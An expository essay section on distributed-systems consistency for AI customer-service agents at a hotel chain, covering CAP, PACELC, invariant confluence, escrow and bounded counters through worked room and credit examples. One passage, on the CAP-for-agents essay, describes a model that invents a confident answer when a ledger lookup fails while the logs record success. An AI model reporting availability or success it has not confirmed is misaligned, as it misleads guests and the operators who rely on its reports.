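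Computer scientists have known about such hidden channels since Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). In Lamport's example, a person makes request A on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who makes request B on a second computer. The system has no record of the call, so it may order B before A. This happens routinely with customer-service agents, because guests compare offers, forward screenshots and come back under a different email address.

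Lamport suggested two remedies, and both apply here. The first is for the people involved to pass the timestamp along themselves. The hotel could put a reference code in every promise, and if the husband types it in, his instance can use it to determine how recent a copy of the ledger it needs. This takes little work, but it fails whenever a guest describes the promise in his own words instead. The second remedy is to order events by physical time.

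Viotti and Vukolić describe a model called real-time causal consistency, in which unrelated writes must take effect in the order they really happened. However, their definition sets no deadline for a finished write to become visible to readers, so without a guarantee about reads, the husband's instance could still miss the promise.

### Linearizability and strict serializability

Under linearizability, each operation on a record appears to take effect at a single moment between its start and its end, so any read that starts after a write has finished must reflect that write. If the London instance finishes writing the $80 at 21:00, any instance that looks up the credit at 21:03 will find it. An instance that checks the waiver at 18:10 will likewise find that the manager withdrew it at 18:00.

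Linearizability does not guarantee that a value an instance read earlier is still current. If an instance read the authorisation at 17:50, the answer was correct then, but the instance won't be notified if the authorisation has changed by 18:10, so it has to check again.

Jepsen classes linearizability as a guarantee about single objects, which usually means one record. Two instances can therefore both read the two complaint records, get current values of $0, and each write $60. Lost updates are also possible if reading and writing are separate operations. An instance can prevent them by using a single operation such as "add $30" or "write $50 only if the total is still $20".

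Strict serializability combines the two families. Transactions appear to run one at a time, in an order that matches real time. Jepsen's *Strong Serializability*, another name for the same model, suggests thinking of the whole database as one linearizable object. An instance that starts a transaction at 18:10 to check the waiver and record a promise must see the withdrawal. For the last room, Ana's instance would check the count, reduce it to zero and record the offer in one transaction at 20:03. Ben's instance, starting at 20:04, would find no room to offer.

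The delay is short by an agent's standards. Brooker and colleagues report that 99% of commits took about 30 milliseconds or less when their database spanned two American regions, compared with 7.4 milliseconds in one region. Their database offers slightly less than strict serializability, but even if the full guarantee took several times as long, a guest waiting for a typed reply wouldn't notice. The more serious problem is that some parts of a strongly consistent system must stop answering during a partition.

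Strict serializability does not cover promises that instances make without recording them in the ledger. If Ana's instance offers her the room at 20:03 but records nothing until she pays at 20:20, Ben's instance can read a correct count of 1 at 20:04 and offer him the room too.

### Do the hotel and the guest agree?

All these guarantees concern records, but Carla cares about what the hotel owes her. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) defines the property she needs. Two parties are aligned if, whenever the creditor infers a commitment from the messages it has seen, the debtor infers the same commitment. The definition is deliberately one-sided. If Carla believes the hotel owes her $80 and the hotel doesn't believe this, the parties are misaligned, but Chopra and Singh see no harm in a debtor who believes in a commitment that the creditor has forgotten. A hotel can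 still be harmed in that case, because a room held for somebody who thinks the offer has lapsed may stay empty.

Parties can fall out of alignment even if both behave perfectly. In one of the paper's examples, a bookseller offers Alice a book for $12. Alice pays as the seller cancels the offer, and their messages cross. She thinks the seller owes her a book, while the seller thinks her payment came too late. Neither has a neutral reason to prefer their own view, so they have to agree in advance which event takes priority. If payment takes priority, a seller who receives it after cancelling must send a new message confirming the commitment. If cancellation does, Alice must release the seller. The hotel would face the same race if it withdrew an offer to Ana at 20:20, just as she paid.

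Chopra and Singh prove that a small set of such rules keeps all parties aligned without any of them having to wait for permission. The proof assumes that messages arrive reliably and in order, and compares the parties' views only when no message is in transit. In *Generalized Commitment Alignment* (2015), the same researchers concede that shortcomings limited the earlier approach's practical use.

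The most important assumption for the hotel is that each party has a single sequence of observations. Ana does, but the hotel group doesn't, because its observations are spread across hundreds of contexts. A ledger can give the hotel something close to a single sequence, and the storage guarantees determine how close. With Read Your Writes and one session per guest, the hotel can see in the morning what it promised Carla at night. Linearizability also lets it see that promise when her husband asks in his own session.

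Alignment doesn't prevent overselling, because the hotel could acknowledge to both Ana and Ben that it owes each of them the last room. Invariants such as the 10-room limit depend on snapshot isolation or serializability. Real-time order matters less, because a serializable database would never let the total exceed ten, even if it ran transactions in a strange order.

### Definitions for agents

Researchers have only recently begun to restate these models for agents. In a March 2026 position paper, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues wrote that consistency for memory shared by several agents "has not been formally defined". They divide the problem into when and in what order an agent's writes become visible, and how a reader should reconcile conflicting records. The guarantees above mostly address visibility and order. Reconciling is harder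 for agents because a shared memory may hold plans, evidence and tool results, and two entries can contradict each other in meaning even when they are in different records.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, June 2026) formally defines part of this and lists five anomalies. Khan models each agent operation as a read, a period of generation lasting seconds or minutes, and a write. In the paper's main example, a flight-booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it drafts the reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the flight for 14 June.

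| Anomaly | Meaning | Hotel example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stale-generation | An agent acts on a value that another agent changed while it was generating | An instance promises a waiver after the manager has withdrawn it |
| Phantom-tool | An agent plans to use a tool that disappears before it acts | An instance tries to arrange late checkout just after the hotel removes that function |
| Causal-cascade | An action stands after the system has reversed another action it relied on | An airport pickup stays booked after the room booking falls through |
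| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended | A confirmation email goes out before the booking |
| Split-view | Two agents read different values from different copies | London and Singapore show different credits for Carla |

Stale-generation has a precise definition. It occurs if agent i reads a record, another agent j writes a different value to it, and i then commits its own work, so that

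read time of i < write time of j < write time of i.

Khan shows that a correct snapshot doesn't prevent this. The flight agent read the correct date, but the date was no longer correct by the time the agent committed. Preventing stale-generation would also have stopped the two $60 credits, provided each instance had read the record that the other wrote.

But the definition depends on what counts as a write. In the original timeline, Ana's and Ben's instances made their promises at 20:03 and 20:04, before anyone had changed the room count. A detector built on Khan's definition would find nothing wrong until Ben's booking at 20:25. To catch the clash earlier, the hotel would have to treat each promise as a write.

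Khan arranges four of the anomalies into levels. L0 permits all four, and each higher level excludes one more, starting with stale-generation at L1, then causal-cascade at L2, tool-effect reordering at L3 and phantom-tool at L4. Split-view is separate because the main model has only one copy of the data. The order is a matter of convenience, and Khan points out that the 23 other orders would be equally valid, so a hotel that often changes its tools could deal with phantom-tool first. Khan describes the anomalies as related to classical ones and presents computer-checked proofs as the paper's contribution. The proofs cover software for every level, but the L3 and L4 software has run only in simulated tests. Khan ran L1 with live models, and L2 prevented causal-cascade in all 120 live sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew a plan.

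It is unclear how often stale-generation occurs in practice. It appeared in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions across three kinds of task, but Khan designed the tasks at both extremes to produce those results. A stale value may also be harmless. Khan found that a fresh value would have changed an agent's decision between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the agent's role. An instance assessing a credit against the $100 cap is probably near the top of that range, because its decision depends directly on the number it read.

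### The weakest guarantee for each contradiction

The table below gives the weakest of these guarantees that would prevent each contradiction, assuming that instances record every promise.

| Contradiction | Weakest sufficient guarantee | What else it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of the ledger disagree permanently | Eventual consistency | Updates pause long enough to spread |
| A returning guest gets a different answer | Read Your Writes | One session per guest, and a way to recognise the guest |
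| Instances sell more than 10 rooms | Snapshot isolation | One shared count, with check and offer in the same transaction |
| Credits exceed $100, with one total per guest | Snapshot isolation | Every credit updates the total in the transaction that reads it |
| Credits exceed $100, with one record per complaint | Serializability | Check and promise in the same transaction |
| Two firms get the same meeting room, as separate entries | Serializability | Check and promise in the same transaction |
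| A guest's companion asks about a promise from another chat | Linearizability | The instance looks it up after the companion asks, and can find the right record |
| A promise relies on withdrawn permission | Strict serializability | The instance checks the permission in the transaction that records the promise |

Every row also assumes that the record captures what the instance promised. Suppose an instance tells the law firm that nobody else will use the meeting room on Friday, but records only "meeting room, Friday, law firm, 09:00–12:00 and 14:00–17:00". A second instance reads this entry as soon as it is written and gives the free lunchtime slot to the software company. This breaks the sole-use promise even though the transactions were strictly serializable. Chopra and Singh treat differences in meaning as a separate cause of misalignment, which their 2009 rules don't address. Consistency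 guarantees order the records, but the hotel still has to define "sole use" and make sure every instance records it.

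## What the CAP theorem forces a deployment to choose

The guarantees that protect the last room and the $100 cap require the London and Singapore copies of the ledger to exchange messages while a guest waits. If the link between them fails, instances on both sides can still chat with guests, but the hotel must decide what they may promise. In 2000, computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved a precise version of this in their 2002 paper *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. It is now called the CAP theorem, after the properties' initials.

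### The theorem and its proof

Gilbert and Lynch define the three terms narrowly. Consistency means linearizability. Availability means that every request to a working node (here, one site's copy of the ledger) must get a response. The response may take any length of time, but the node must give one even if it can't reach any other node. Partition tolerance means keeping both properties even though the network may lose any number of messages.

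The proof needs only two booking sites and one room. Both sites record the room as "free", and then the link between them fails, so no message gets through.

1. Ana books the room in London. Availability requires London to complete her booking without hearing from Singapore, so it changes its record to "taken" and confirms.
2. A minute later, Ben's instance asks the Singapore copy whether the room is free. Availability requires Singapore to answer as well.
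3. Singapore has received nothing since the link failed. From where it stands, everything looks just as it would if Ana had never booked, and in that case the only correct answer would be "free". It can't respond differently to two situations it can't tell apart, so it answers "free".
4. Ben's look-up started after Ana's booking had finished, so consistency requires the answer "taken".

This rules out every possible design, because the information Singapore needs is in London. A better database or a more capable model would face the same problem.

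Gilbert and Lynch prove that the theorem still holds when the nodes have timers. A timer lets Singapore work out that a message has probably gone missing, but not what the message contained. Timers do help when no messages are lost. Without them, a node can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one, so a system that always responds can't guarantee consistency even when every message eventually arrives. With timers, such a system can stay consistent unless the network loses messages, in which case it may give stale answers. Gilbert and Lynch describe a system that also limits how long stale answers can continue after the network recovers.

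Booking a room involves checking a count and then changing it, but the same reasoning applies. If each site must accept any booking that looks valid, both will sell the room. A chat agent can always type something, so the definition of a response matters here. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, allow an available system to turn down a transaction only if the transaction aborts itself or would break a rule on the data it can see. "We're full" is therefore a proper response if Singapore's copy shows no rooms. "I can't check at the moment" isn't one if the copy shows a free room, so an instance that gives this reply is unavailable under this definition, however quickly it answers.

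### Why "pick two of three" is misleading

A hotel can't opt out of network partitions, because it doesn't get to decide whether a cable fails. The common summary of the theorem, "consistency, availability, partition tolerance: pick two", wrongly suggests that it can. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (Lee, Bateni and colleagues, 2021) recounts Brewer's 2012 clarification that partitions are not optional and that the design problem is how to trade consistency against availability when one occurs. While the link works, the hotel can have both. During an outage, it can choose differently for different operations, for example by refusing to sell the last room while still answering questions about breakfast.

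*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) treats partition tolerance as an assumption about which faults may occur. It also distinguishes the theorem's definition of availability from uptime, the share of requests that a service handles. A database that sends all writes through one leader can have excellent uptime and still count as unavailable, because a client that loses contact with the leader can't write. But a system that takes a week to answer counts as available.

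The missing time limit also weakens the theorem. Kleppmann notes that if every partition eventually ends, a consistent system can wait until then to respond and still meet the definition of availability. The theorem therefore depends on partitions that may last forever, and during those even eventual consistency is impossible. He restates the theorem to avoid this problem, but calls the outcome "arguably not a very interesting or insightful result". The hotel still has to choose, because an outage can last longer than Ben is willing to wait.

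Kleppmann suggests asking instead which operations have to wait for the network. Linearizability makes both reads and writes wait. Causal consistency lets both proceed without waiting, and no stronger guarantee allows this. Read Your Writes is weaker, so it can also hold during a partition, but only for a guest who keeps using the same copy. During an outage, the session manager can't redirect Carla's morning look-up from Singapore to London, where her $80 credit is recorded. Serializability also requires coordination. Snapshot isolation does too if it has to protect a count that both sites can change, because the sites have to compare their writes.

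A third copy of the ledger would reduce the number of instances that face the choice, because some algorithms need replies from only a majority of copies. With copies in London, Singapore and Frankfurt, instances that could reach London or Frankfurt could keep selling rooms if Singapore lost its links. Instances that could reach only Singapore would still be cut off from the majority.

### What counts as a partition for an agent

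An instance that can't reach the ledger is cut off by a network partition. Some writers apply the theorem much more widely. tianpan.co's *The CAP Theorem for AI Agents*, a popular essay, treats other failures as equivalent to a network partition: an irrelevant model response, a tool call that times out, a missing knowledge source and output in the wrong format. It repeats the "pick two" formula but says its version isn't a formal theorem.

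The essay is right that an agent has to say something when a look-up fails, and that it may invent a plausible answer while the logs record a success. Suppose Ben's instance gets no reply from the ledger and tells him, "Yes, we have one room left." The model, rather than the manager, has then chosen availability for the hotel. The essay advises developers to decide in advance whether each failed call should lead to a retry, a refusal or a handover to someone else, which is good advice whatever caused the failure.

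But most of the failures on the essay's list are not partitions. An irrelevant response comes from a component that is reachable but wrong, whereas a partition loses messages. No system can guarantee both consistency and availability during a partition, but a program can detect a badly formatted date and ask the model to try again. A developer who attributes such errors to the CAP theorem may tolerate ones that are fixable.

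A failed tool call can belong to either group. Gilbert and Lynch note that one can model any lost message as a momentary partition, so a ledger call that gets no reply counts as a partition until the ledger responds, which may happen on a retry two seconds later. An error message such as "no such date" shows that the ledger is reachable. The software around the instance should report these two outcomes differently, so that the instance doesn't mistake a missing reply for "no rooms".

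A long inference is not a partition either, although an instance that spends a minute generating a reply sends nothing during that time and may look disconnected to the rest of the system. Kleppmann lists pauses like this separately from lost messages. When the instance finishes, it can still use the network to check the ledger before it replies. Anything it read a minute ago may be out of date, but stale reads need a different remedy from partitions.

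Instances can't see each other's context, but they aren't partitioned if they can all reach a shared ledger and pass information through it. Without a ledger, Ana's and Ben's instances are always in the position of the two sites in the proof. A hotel that runs its agent this way has chosen availability over consistency, perhaps without realising it.

An instance can't observe a partition directly. It can only tell that a request hasn't been answered yet, so the hotel has to set a time limit. Lee and colleagues measure network latency, the time messages take to arrive, and treat a partition as infinite latency. They also measure inconsistency and unavailability as lengths of time, and show that if latency grows without limit, at least one of the two must as well. They built one mechanism that limits inconsistency and lets users wait longer, and another that limits the wait and lets inconsistency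 grow. A time limit on ledger calls combines the two approaches. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, a slow network would trigger the outage rules many times a day. A limit of five seconds would avoid most of these false alarms, and guests in a chat would probably tolerate the occasional delay.

### The trade-off when the network is working

Daniel Abadi, a database researcher, argued that CAP overlooks a trade-off that designers face all the time. His extended version is PACELC (pronounced "pass-elk"): if there is a Partition, choose Availability or Consistency; Else, choose Latency or Consistency. In Golab (2018), *Proving PACELC*, this becomes a theorem. Suppose a write and a read of the same record overlap in time, and every message takes at least d to arrive. If the system is always consistent, the read's duration r and the write's duration w must satisfy

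r + w ≥ d.

If the read returns the new value, a message carrying information about the write must have reached the reader before the read ended. If it returns the old value, a message from the reader must have reached the writer before the write ended. Otherwise the write could have finished before the read began with no difference detectable on either side, and the old value would then be wrong. Either way, at least one message must pass between the two sides while the operations are in progress. Golab also uses this bound to give a second proof of the CAP theorem, since operations that must take as long as the messages can never finish if no message arrives.

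London and Singapore are roughly 10,900 kilometres apart, and light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so d is at least 54 milliseconds. Many systems avoid the delay by reading the nearest copy. AWS's *Consistency is the new latency* gives an invented example in which an agent in the United States updates a stock figure from 0 to 500. The Mumbai copy is two seconds behind, so another instance reads 0 there, announces that the product has sold out and stops the sale. The network was congested but still working, so the CAP theorem didn't force this mistake. The designers had accepted stale reads in exchange for speed. AWS sells the databases it recommends as a fix, but its example does show how badly this trade-off can work out for an agent.

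The delay is small compared with the time a model takes to write. Bailis and colleagues calculated, from measured network delays, that committing a transaction between Virginia and Oregon takes about 83 milliseconds. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 typically took 0.85 seconds to produce its first token and then wrote 78 tokens a second. At that speed, a 150-token reply takes

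0.85 + 150/78 ≈ 2.8 seconds,

and the commit adds about 3%. The same source gives 67 seconds to the first token for GPT-5.5 Pro with extended thinking, which makes the commit negligible. These figures come from a marketing blog and newer models have since appeared, but even a model ten times faster would take more than three times as long as the commit.

It is therefore practical for the hotel to coordinate every time an instance makes a promise, and it doesn't need to coordinate during the rest of the conversation. An instance can answer general questions from the nearest copy, then check the authoritative ledger once, just before it commits the hotel to something. In a ten-message chat with one promise, this adds 83 milliseconds. If the check fails, the instance has to write a different reply, which takes another 2.8 seconds.

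Coordination also limits how many promises per second can involve the same record, because conflicting transactions have to take turns. Bailis and colleagues calculate a maximum of 12 transactions a second if each takes 83 milliseconds, and slightly more than two a second if they span eight Amazon locations around the world. Either rate is enough for a hotel that sells a room every ten minutes, but not for a ticket agency with thousands of buyers after the same seats. Both rates assume that the model isn't writing during the transaction. If each transaction stayed open for the whole reply, the maximum would fall to about one every three seconds.

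### What a cut-off instance can say

Suppose the link to Singapore fails at 20:00, when one room is left, and Ben asks for it at 20:05. His instance can refuse, saying that it can't confirm bookings at the moment. This protects the 10-room limit, but the hotel loses a sale if the room is still free.

It can instead promise the room on the strength of its last information. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the chance p that London has already sold it. If a sale earns m and an oversold room costs c, the expected gain from promising is

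(1 − p)m − pc,

which is positive only when p < m/(m + c). Suppose a sale earns the hotel $100, while finding Ben a room elsewhere and giving him a guest credit costs $300. Promising then pays only if p is below 25%. At the earlier rate of one random sale every ten minutes, p passes 25% less than three minutes after the link fails. By 20:05 it is 39%, and the hotel should expect to lose about $57 by promising.

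The result changes if five rooms were free at 20:00. One booking in Singapore then causes overselling only if London sells all five, and the chance of that is still about 18% after half an hour. Each further promise from Singapore increases the risk, unless the two sites have agreed beforehand how many rooms each may sell without checking with the other. The calculation also leaves out the harm to Ben if he arrives at midnight and finds no room.

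The remaining option is a conditional promise, such as "The room is held for you, subject to confirmation." This seems to get around the theorem, because Ben gets an immediate reply and the hotel doesn't commit to more rooms than it has.

### Does a conditional promise escape the theorem?

The hotel's usual offer already depends on Ben paying by nine. The conditional promise also depends on the ledger confirming that the room is free. If London has sold the room to Ana, the ledger won't confirm it and the hotel owes Ben nothing. The hotel could make the same conditional promise to a hundred guests without contradicting itself.

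But Ben asked for a room and still doesn't have one. The instance has only put his name down in case the room is free, which is a different request. Both sites can accept any number of these requests and merge their lists later, a property called invariant confluence, but they can't do this with two bookings for one room. The theorem still restricts bookings, but not the operation the hotel has offered Ben instead. By Bailis and colleagues' definition, his booking has neither succeeded nor failed. The hotel is in effect waiting for the partition to end before it answers, as Kleppmann described, except that it tells Ben about the wait.

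Telling Ben is useful because he can then decide whether to wait or look elsewhere. But the message shouldn't say the room is "held", because that means no other guest can take it, and Singapore can't stop London from selling it. If both sites say "held", they have made contradictory promises again. An accurate message would be: "I've requested the last room for you. I can't confirm it yet, and it may already have gone. We won't charge you unless we confirm." The developer should supply this as fixed text, because a model that rephrases it may leave out the condition. The tribunal in Jake Moffatt's case held the airline to what its chatbot had told him, so the hotel can't count on a condition that Ben never saw.

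The hotel must also be able to keep every other promise in its message during an outage. It may break the promise "We'll confirm by ten" if the link is still down then. "If you haven't heard from us by ten, your request has lapsed" is safer, because Ben can apply that rule without hearing anything. A confirmation sent at 21:58 might still fail to reach him, and the hotel would then hold a room for a guest who has given up on it, which wastes the room but leaves no one stranded. The confirmation also has to come from software that will still be running when the link returns. Otherwise the hotel has made the same mistake as the chatbot that promised a reminder it could not send.

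### A choice for each of the hotel's promises

The manager has to settle these rules in advance, since a cut-off instance may have no way to ask.

| Request during the partition | What the instance should do | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The last room tonight | Take a request and promise nothing yet | Overselling is likely and leaves a guest without a bed |
| A room, when many were free at last contact | Promise it, up to a limit | The other site is unlikely to sell them all |
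| A $40 guest credit for a cold shower | Promise it | The possible overspend is small and has a known maximum |
| Sole use of the meeting room on Friday | Take a request | No other room will do, and the firm can usually wait |
| "When will my credit arrive?" | Say that any credit already promised still stands | This is true whatever the ledger contains |
| A waiver that depends on the manager's permission | Record the cancellation request and leave the waiver open | The manager may have withdrawn permission |
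| The cancellation fee under the written policy | Answer as usual, if the booking is in the local copy | The answer doesn't depend on other guests |

The hotel can calculate the most it could overspend on guest credits. If each site enforces the $100 cap on the credits it can see, one guest can collect at most $200, and only by reaching both sites during the outage. If 20 guests did this, the hotel would overspend by at most $2,000. Refusing every complaint until the link returned could easily do more damage. Banks have long accepted a similar risk by letting cash machines work offline with a limit on withdrawals.

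The Singapore instance can answer Carla's question about her credit without coordination. It can't see the $80, so it shouldn't say that she has no credit or work out a new amount. It can say, "I can't see your latest details, but any credit we've promised you still stands." The hotel already owes her whatever it promised, so this reply adds no obligation.

The waiver is riskier than a single credit because one mistake can affect many guests. If the manager withdrew permission just after the link failed, every waiver Singapore promised during the outage would be unauthorised, and a rail strike might bring 200 requests in an hour. The instance can instead record that the guest asked to cancel at 18:10, so the delay doesn't increase her fee. It can also promise that she can keep her booking if the hotel refuses the waiver. That promise is safe during a partition because her room stays booked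 in the ledger until the cancellation goes through, so neither site will sell it to anyone else.

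## Deciding which promises an instance may make alone

When the link between London and Singapore fails, instances can safely keep making some promises but must hold back others, and the manager needs to know in advance which are which. Bailis and colleagues devised a test for this. The result depends only on the hotel's rules and the actions that affect them, so it is the same for any database or model.

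### The test

1. Write the rule as an invariant, such as "never more rooms sold than the 10 available".
2. List the actions that affect it. For room stock, these are selling a room, cancelling a booking and closing a room for repairs.
3. Take the actions two at a time, including each action paired with itself. Start from a valid state, let each copy of the ledger carry out one of the two without hearing from the other, and merge the results. If two valid results can merge into an invalid one, those actions need coordination.

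Selling rooms fails the test. Suppose both copies list nine sales. London adds Ana's and Singapore adds Ben's, so each copy lists ten, the maximum, but the merged ledger lists eleven. Selling also conflicts with closing a room, since one copy can record the sale of the last room while the other records its closure. Two cancellations pass because they only reduce the number of rooms sold.

If the ledger stores only a running count and the later write wins when copies merge, both copies hold 10 and so does the merged ledger. The rule seems intact although the hotel has promised eleven rooms. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, warn of the same problem when AI agents share a budget, since two copies can each spend the last unit and then both show a plausible balance of zero. The ledger therefore needs a separate record for every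 promise, and the merge has to keep them all.

Checking pairs of transactions is usually enough. In every failing case Bailis and colleagues found, one transaction on each side exposed the problem, although they acknowledge that more unusual rules might need longer sequences.

### The formal definition and proof

Let D₀ be the ledger's starting state and T the set of transactions that instances may run. The invariant I is a function that returns true for a valid state and false for an invalid one, and ⊔ stands for merging. A state is reachable if some series of transactions from T and merges leads to it from D₀, with every state along the way valid. T is invariant-confluent with respect to I if

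I(Dᵢ ⊔ Dⱼ) = true

for all reachable states Dᵢ and Dⱼ that have a common ancestor. The last condition excludes pairs of states that could never have arisen in the same system.

Bailis and colleagues prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for a system to have four features at once: every copy always satisfies the invariant, every transaction gets a proper response, copies that can communicate end up with the same data, and no transaction waits for another.

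Sufficiency is the easier direction to prove. Each copy runs a transaction on its own data, commits it if the result is valid, and aborts it otherwise. Copies merge whenever they can reach each other, and those merges are valid by definition.

Invariant confluence is also necessary. If T is not invariant-confluent, some pair of valid states with a common ancestor merges into an invalid state. Suppose two servers start in the ancestor state on either side of a broken link, and each runs the transactions that lead to a different one of those two valid states. As in the CAP proof, neither server receives any information from the other, so both must commit. When the link returns, the servers have to converge, and the merged state breaks the invariant. A hotel whose promises fail the test therefore has to give up one of the four features: it can oversell, turn guests away, keep two ledgers that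 never match, or make instances wait for each other.

The theorem covers only rules that somebody has written down. If nobody lists exclusive use of the meeting room as an invariant, the test will pass a double booking. Bailis and colleagues recommend serializable transactions where the rules may be incomplete, and their method for checking whole applications flags any action it doesn't recognise as potentially unsafe. Flagging unrecognised actions is a sensible default for an agent, because a model can make a kind of promise that no developer foresaw.

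### The CALM theorem

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity". Under this theorem, a program can give consistent results without coordination exactly when it is monotonic, meaning that new information never overturns its earlier conclusions. For example, "Ana has asked for a quiet room" stays true whatever information arrives later, but a new booking can make "a room is still free" false.

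The original proof covered only programs in Datalog, a database query language, and Bailis and colleagues left the connection with their own test open. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) brings both into one framework, along with the CAP theorem. Hellerstein calls a decision "fateful" if it rules out a possibility that none of the remaining ones covers. Promising Ana the last room is fateful because Ben can no longer have it, whereas noting her preference rules out nothing. Participants can avoid conflicting fateful decisions by coordinating before one of them decides, or the system can allow only one participant to make that decision. The hotel can use the second approach to turn several failing promises into ones that an instance can make alone.

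### How often real rules pass

Bailis and colleagues applied their test to TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier. Ten of its twelve consistency conditions passed. Most of these require a total to match the entries it sums up, or a record to refer only to records that exist. The other two require order numbers to run in sequence, and they failed because two copies that each issue the next number will issue the same one.

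Even there, little of the work needed coordination. The researchers gave each order a temporary number and took the real one from a single server just before committing. Their prototype processed over 12.7 million new orders a second on 200 servers, 25 times the best earlier result. The hotel shouldn't expect ten out of twelve of its promises to pass, though, because none of the TPC-C conditions limits stock, and the promises guests care about most tend to involve things that can run out. The researchers also suspected that some of the other benchmarks they examined left out rules a real business would have.

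### Sorting the hotel's promises

An instance may log a guest's preference without consulting the others. If one instance notes that Ana wants a quiet room and another notes that she wants a high floor, the merged record contains both requests and breaks no rule. Each instance has promised only to pass her request on. An instance should not promise her a quiet room alone, because quiet rooms are limited and another instance could promise the same one to someone else.

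A small change in a promise can determine whether an instance may make it alone. Bailis and colleagues show that, without coordinating, separate copies can't each grant a specific unique value on request, but they can each choose some unique value, because every copy can draw from its own range. For example, the London instance can start its booking references with L and the Singapore instance with S. Either instance can therefore promise a customer a booking reference on its own, but it must check with the other before promising room 501.

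An instance may make some promises that depend on other promises without coordinating, but not all of them. It can safely add an airport pickup to a booking if nobody can delete the booking. If one instance cancels the booking while another adds the pickup, the merged ledger will contain a pickup for a guest who isn't coming. Both actions are safe if a cancellation also removes everything attached to the booking, including items that arrive in a later merge. The hotel then has to tell the guest that the pickup depends on the booking, or removing the pickup will break a promise.

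An instance may not make promises of guest credits under the $100 cap, sole use of the meeting room or fee waivers alone, because two promises of the same kind can each be valid on their own and still clash in the ways already described.

### Dividing the rooms in advance

O'Neil's escrow method, published in 1986, divides a limited quantity beforehand so that an instance can make some promises alone that would otherwise need coordination. Bailis and colleagues give the example of a $100 bank balance split evenly among five servers. Each server can pay out up to $20 without contacting the others, and the balance can't go below zero.

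Suppose four instances are selling the hotel's ten rooms, with allowances of 3, 3, 2 and 2. Instance B, which holds three, loses contact before anyone has sold a room. The other instances can still reach each other.

| | Without allowances | With allowances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most rooms B can promise | 10 | 3 |
| Most rooms the other three can promise together | 10 | 7 |
| Worst possible total | 20 | 10 |
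| Rooms that stay empty if only the other three have customers | 0 | 3 |

Allowances remove the risk of overselling but may leave up to three rooms unsold. At the earlier figures of $100 earned per sale and $300 lost per oversold room, three unsold rooms cost the hotel as much as one oversold room. Without allowances, the hotel would oversell ten rooms in the worst case.

Rooms can also go unsold when the network is working. If ten guests each reach one of the four instances at random and the allowances stay fixed, the instances will sell about 7.7 rooms on average. The other 2.3 guests will hear that the hotel is full while another instance still has a room.

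Allowances are consistent with the CAP theorem because the instances still coordinate, but they do so before any guest is waiting. Once the hotel has allocated a room to an instance, only that instance has the right to promise it. Zhu and Wang prove a result similar to the CAP theorem for shared budgets, but it applies only to unallocated units.

### Bounded counters

To move allowances around safely, the hotel needs a record of who holds what, and that record must work even if every copy of it is slightly out of date. Balegas, Serra and colleagues designed such a record, called a bounded counter, in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015). It is a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure whose copies can change separately and still merge to the same value. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) explains that ordinary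 CRDTs can't enforce a limit that applies across all copies.

The counter treats the gap between the current value and the limit as a set of rights. With ten free rooms and a limit of zero, there are ten rights to sell. For each pair of holders i and j, R[i][j] records how many rights i has given to j. R[i][i] records the rights that i has created, and U[i] the rights it has used. Holder i may then spend

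rights(i) = R[i][i] + Σ R[j][i] − Σ R[i][j] − U[i],

where both sums run over all the other holders j.

If instance A created all ten rights and gave away 3, 2 and 2, it has 10 − 7 = 3 left. Suppose A sells two rooms and B gives it one more right. A now has 10 + 1 − 7 − 2 = 2. If B's message hasn't arrived yet, A calculates 1 instead and may turn away a guest unnecessarily. It can't oversell, because only A records its own sales and gifts, so the only rights missing from its count are ones that others have given it. Late or repeated messages don't corrupt the record, because its numbers never go down and merging two copies keeps the larger value of each entry.

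Cancellations create new rights, and any holder can record them without asking. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) makes the same point about a health-service budget, where income is always safe to record but purchases must stay within the local share. But the hotel should tie each cancellation to a booking number so that two instances cancelling the same booking don't return the room twice.

Balegas and colleagues tested the counter in three Amazon data centres in the United States and Europe. Clients counted down from 6,000 until nothing was left. The bounded counter never allowed too many decrements, whereas an ordinary eventually consistent counter did, and the excess grew with the number of clients. Under light load, the bounded counter added about 2 milliseconds to an operation. A few operations, mostly near the end, took much longer because a data centre had run out of rights and had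 to fetch more. For the hotel, the main benefit is that it can keep selling during a partition.

In these tests, each data centre was a single holder of rights, however many clients it served. The hotel should do the same, since it can't divide ten rooms among 300 conversations. It could give six rights to the London copy of the ledger and four to the Singapore copy, and let each copy handle its own instances' sales one at a time. Ordinary software should do the counting, because an instruction such as "you may sell three rooms" relies on the model to keep track and can't account for sales in other chats. Zhu and Wang likewise let a model propose spending but not create or refund the right to spend.

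### Transfers and expiring leases

Transfers prevent most stranding while the link works. In Balegas and colleagues' system, a holder that is running low requests half the difference between its supply and that of a better-supplied holder, which never transfers more than half of what it has. If Singapore has no rights left and London has four, London transfers two. Each request includes the number of rights the requester has already received from that holder, so a repeated request doesn't cause a second transfer. During a partition, each side can spend its own rights but can't transfer any to the other.

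If B stays out of contact, the hotel will want its three rooms back. One option is to lease the allowance, so that B may sell until 20:30 and must then stop. This prevents new promises after 20:30, but giving the rooms to other instances at 20:31 still isn't safe, because B could have promised two of them at 20:20 without being able to report it.

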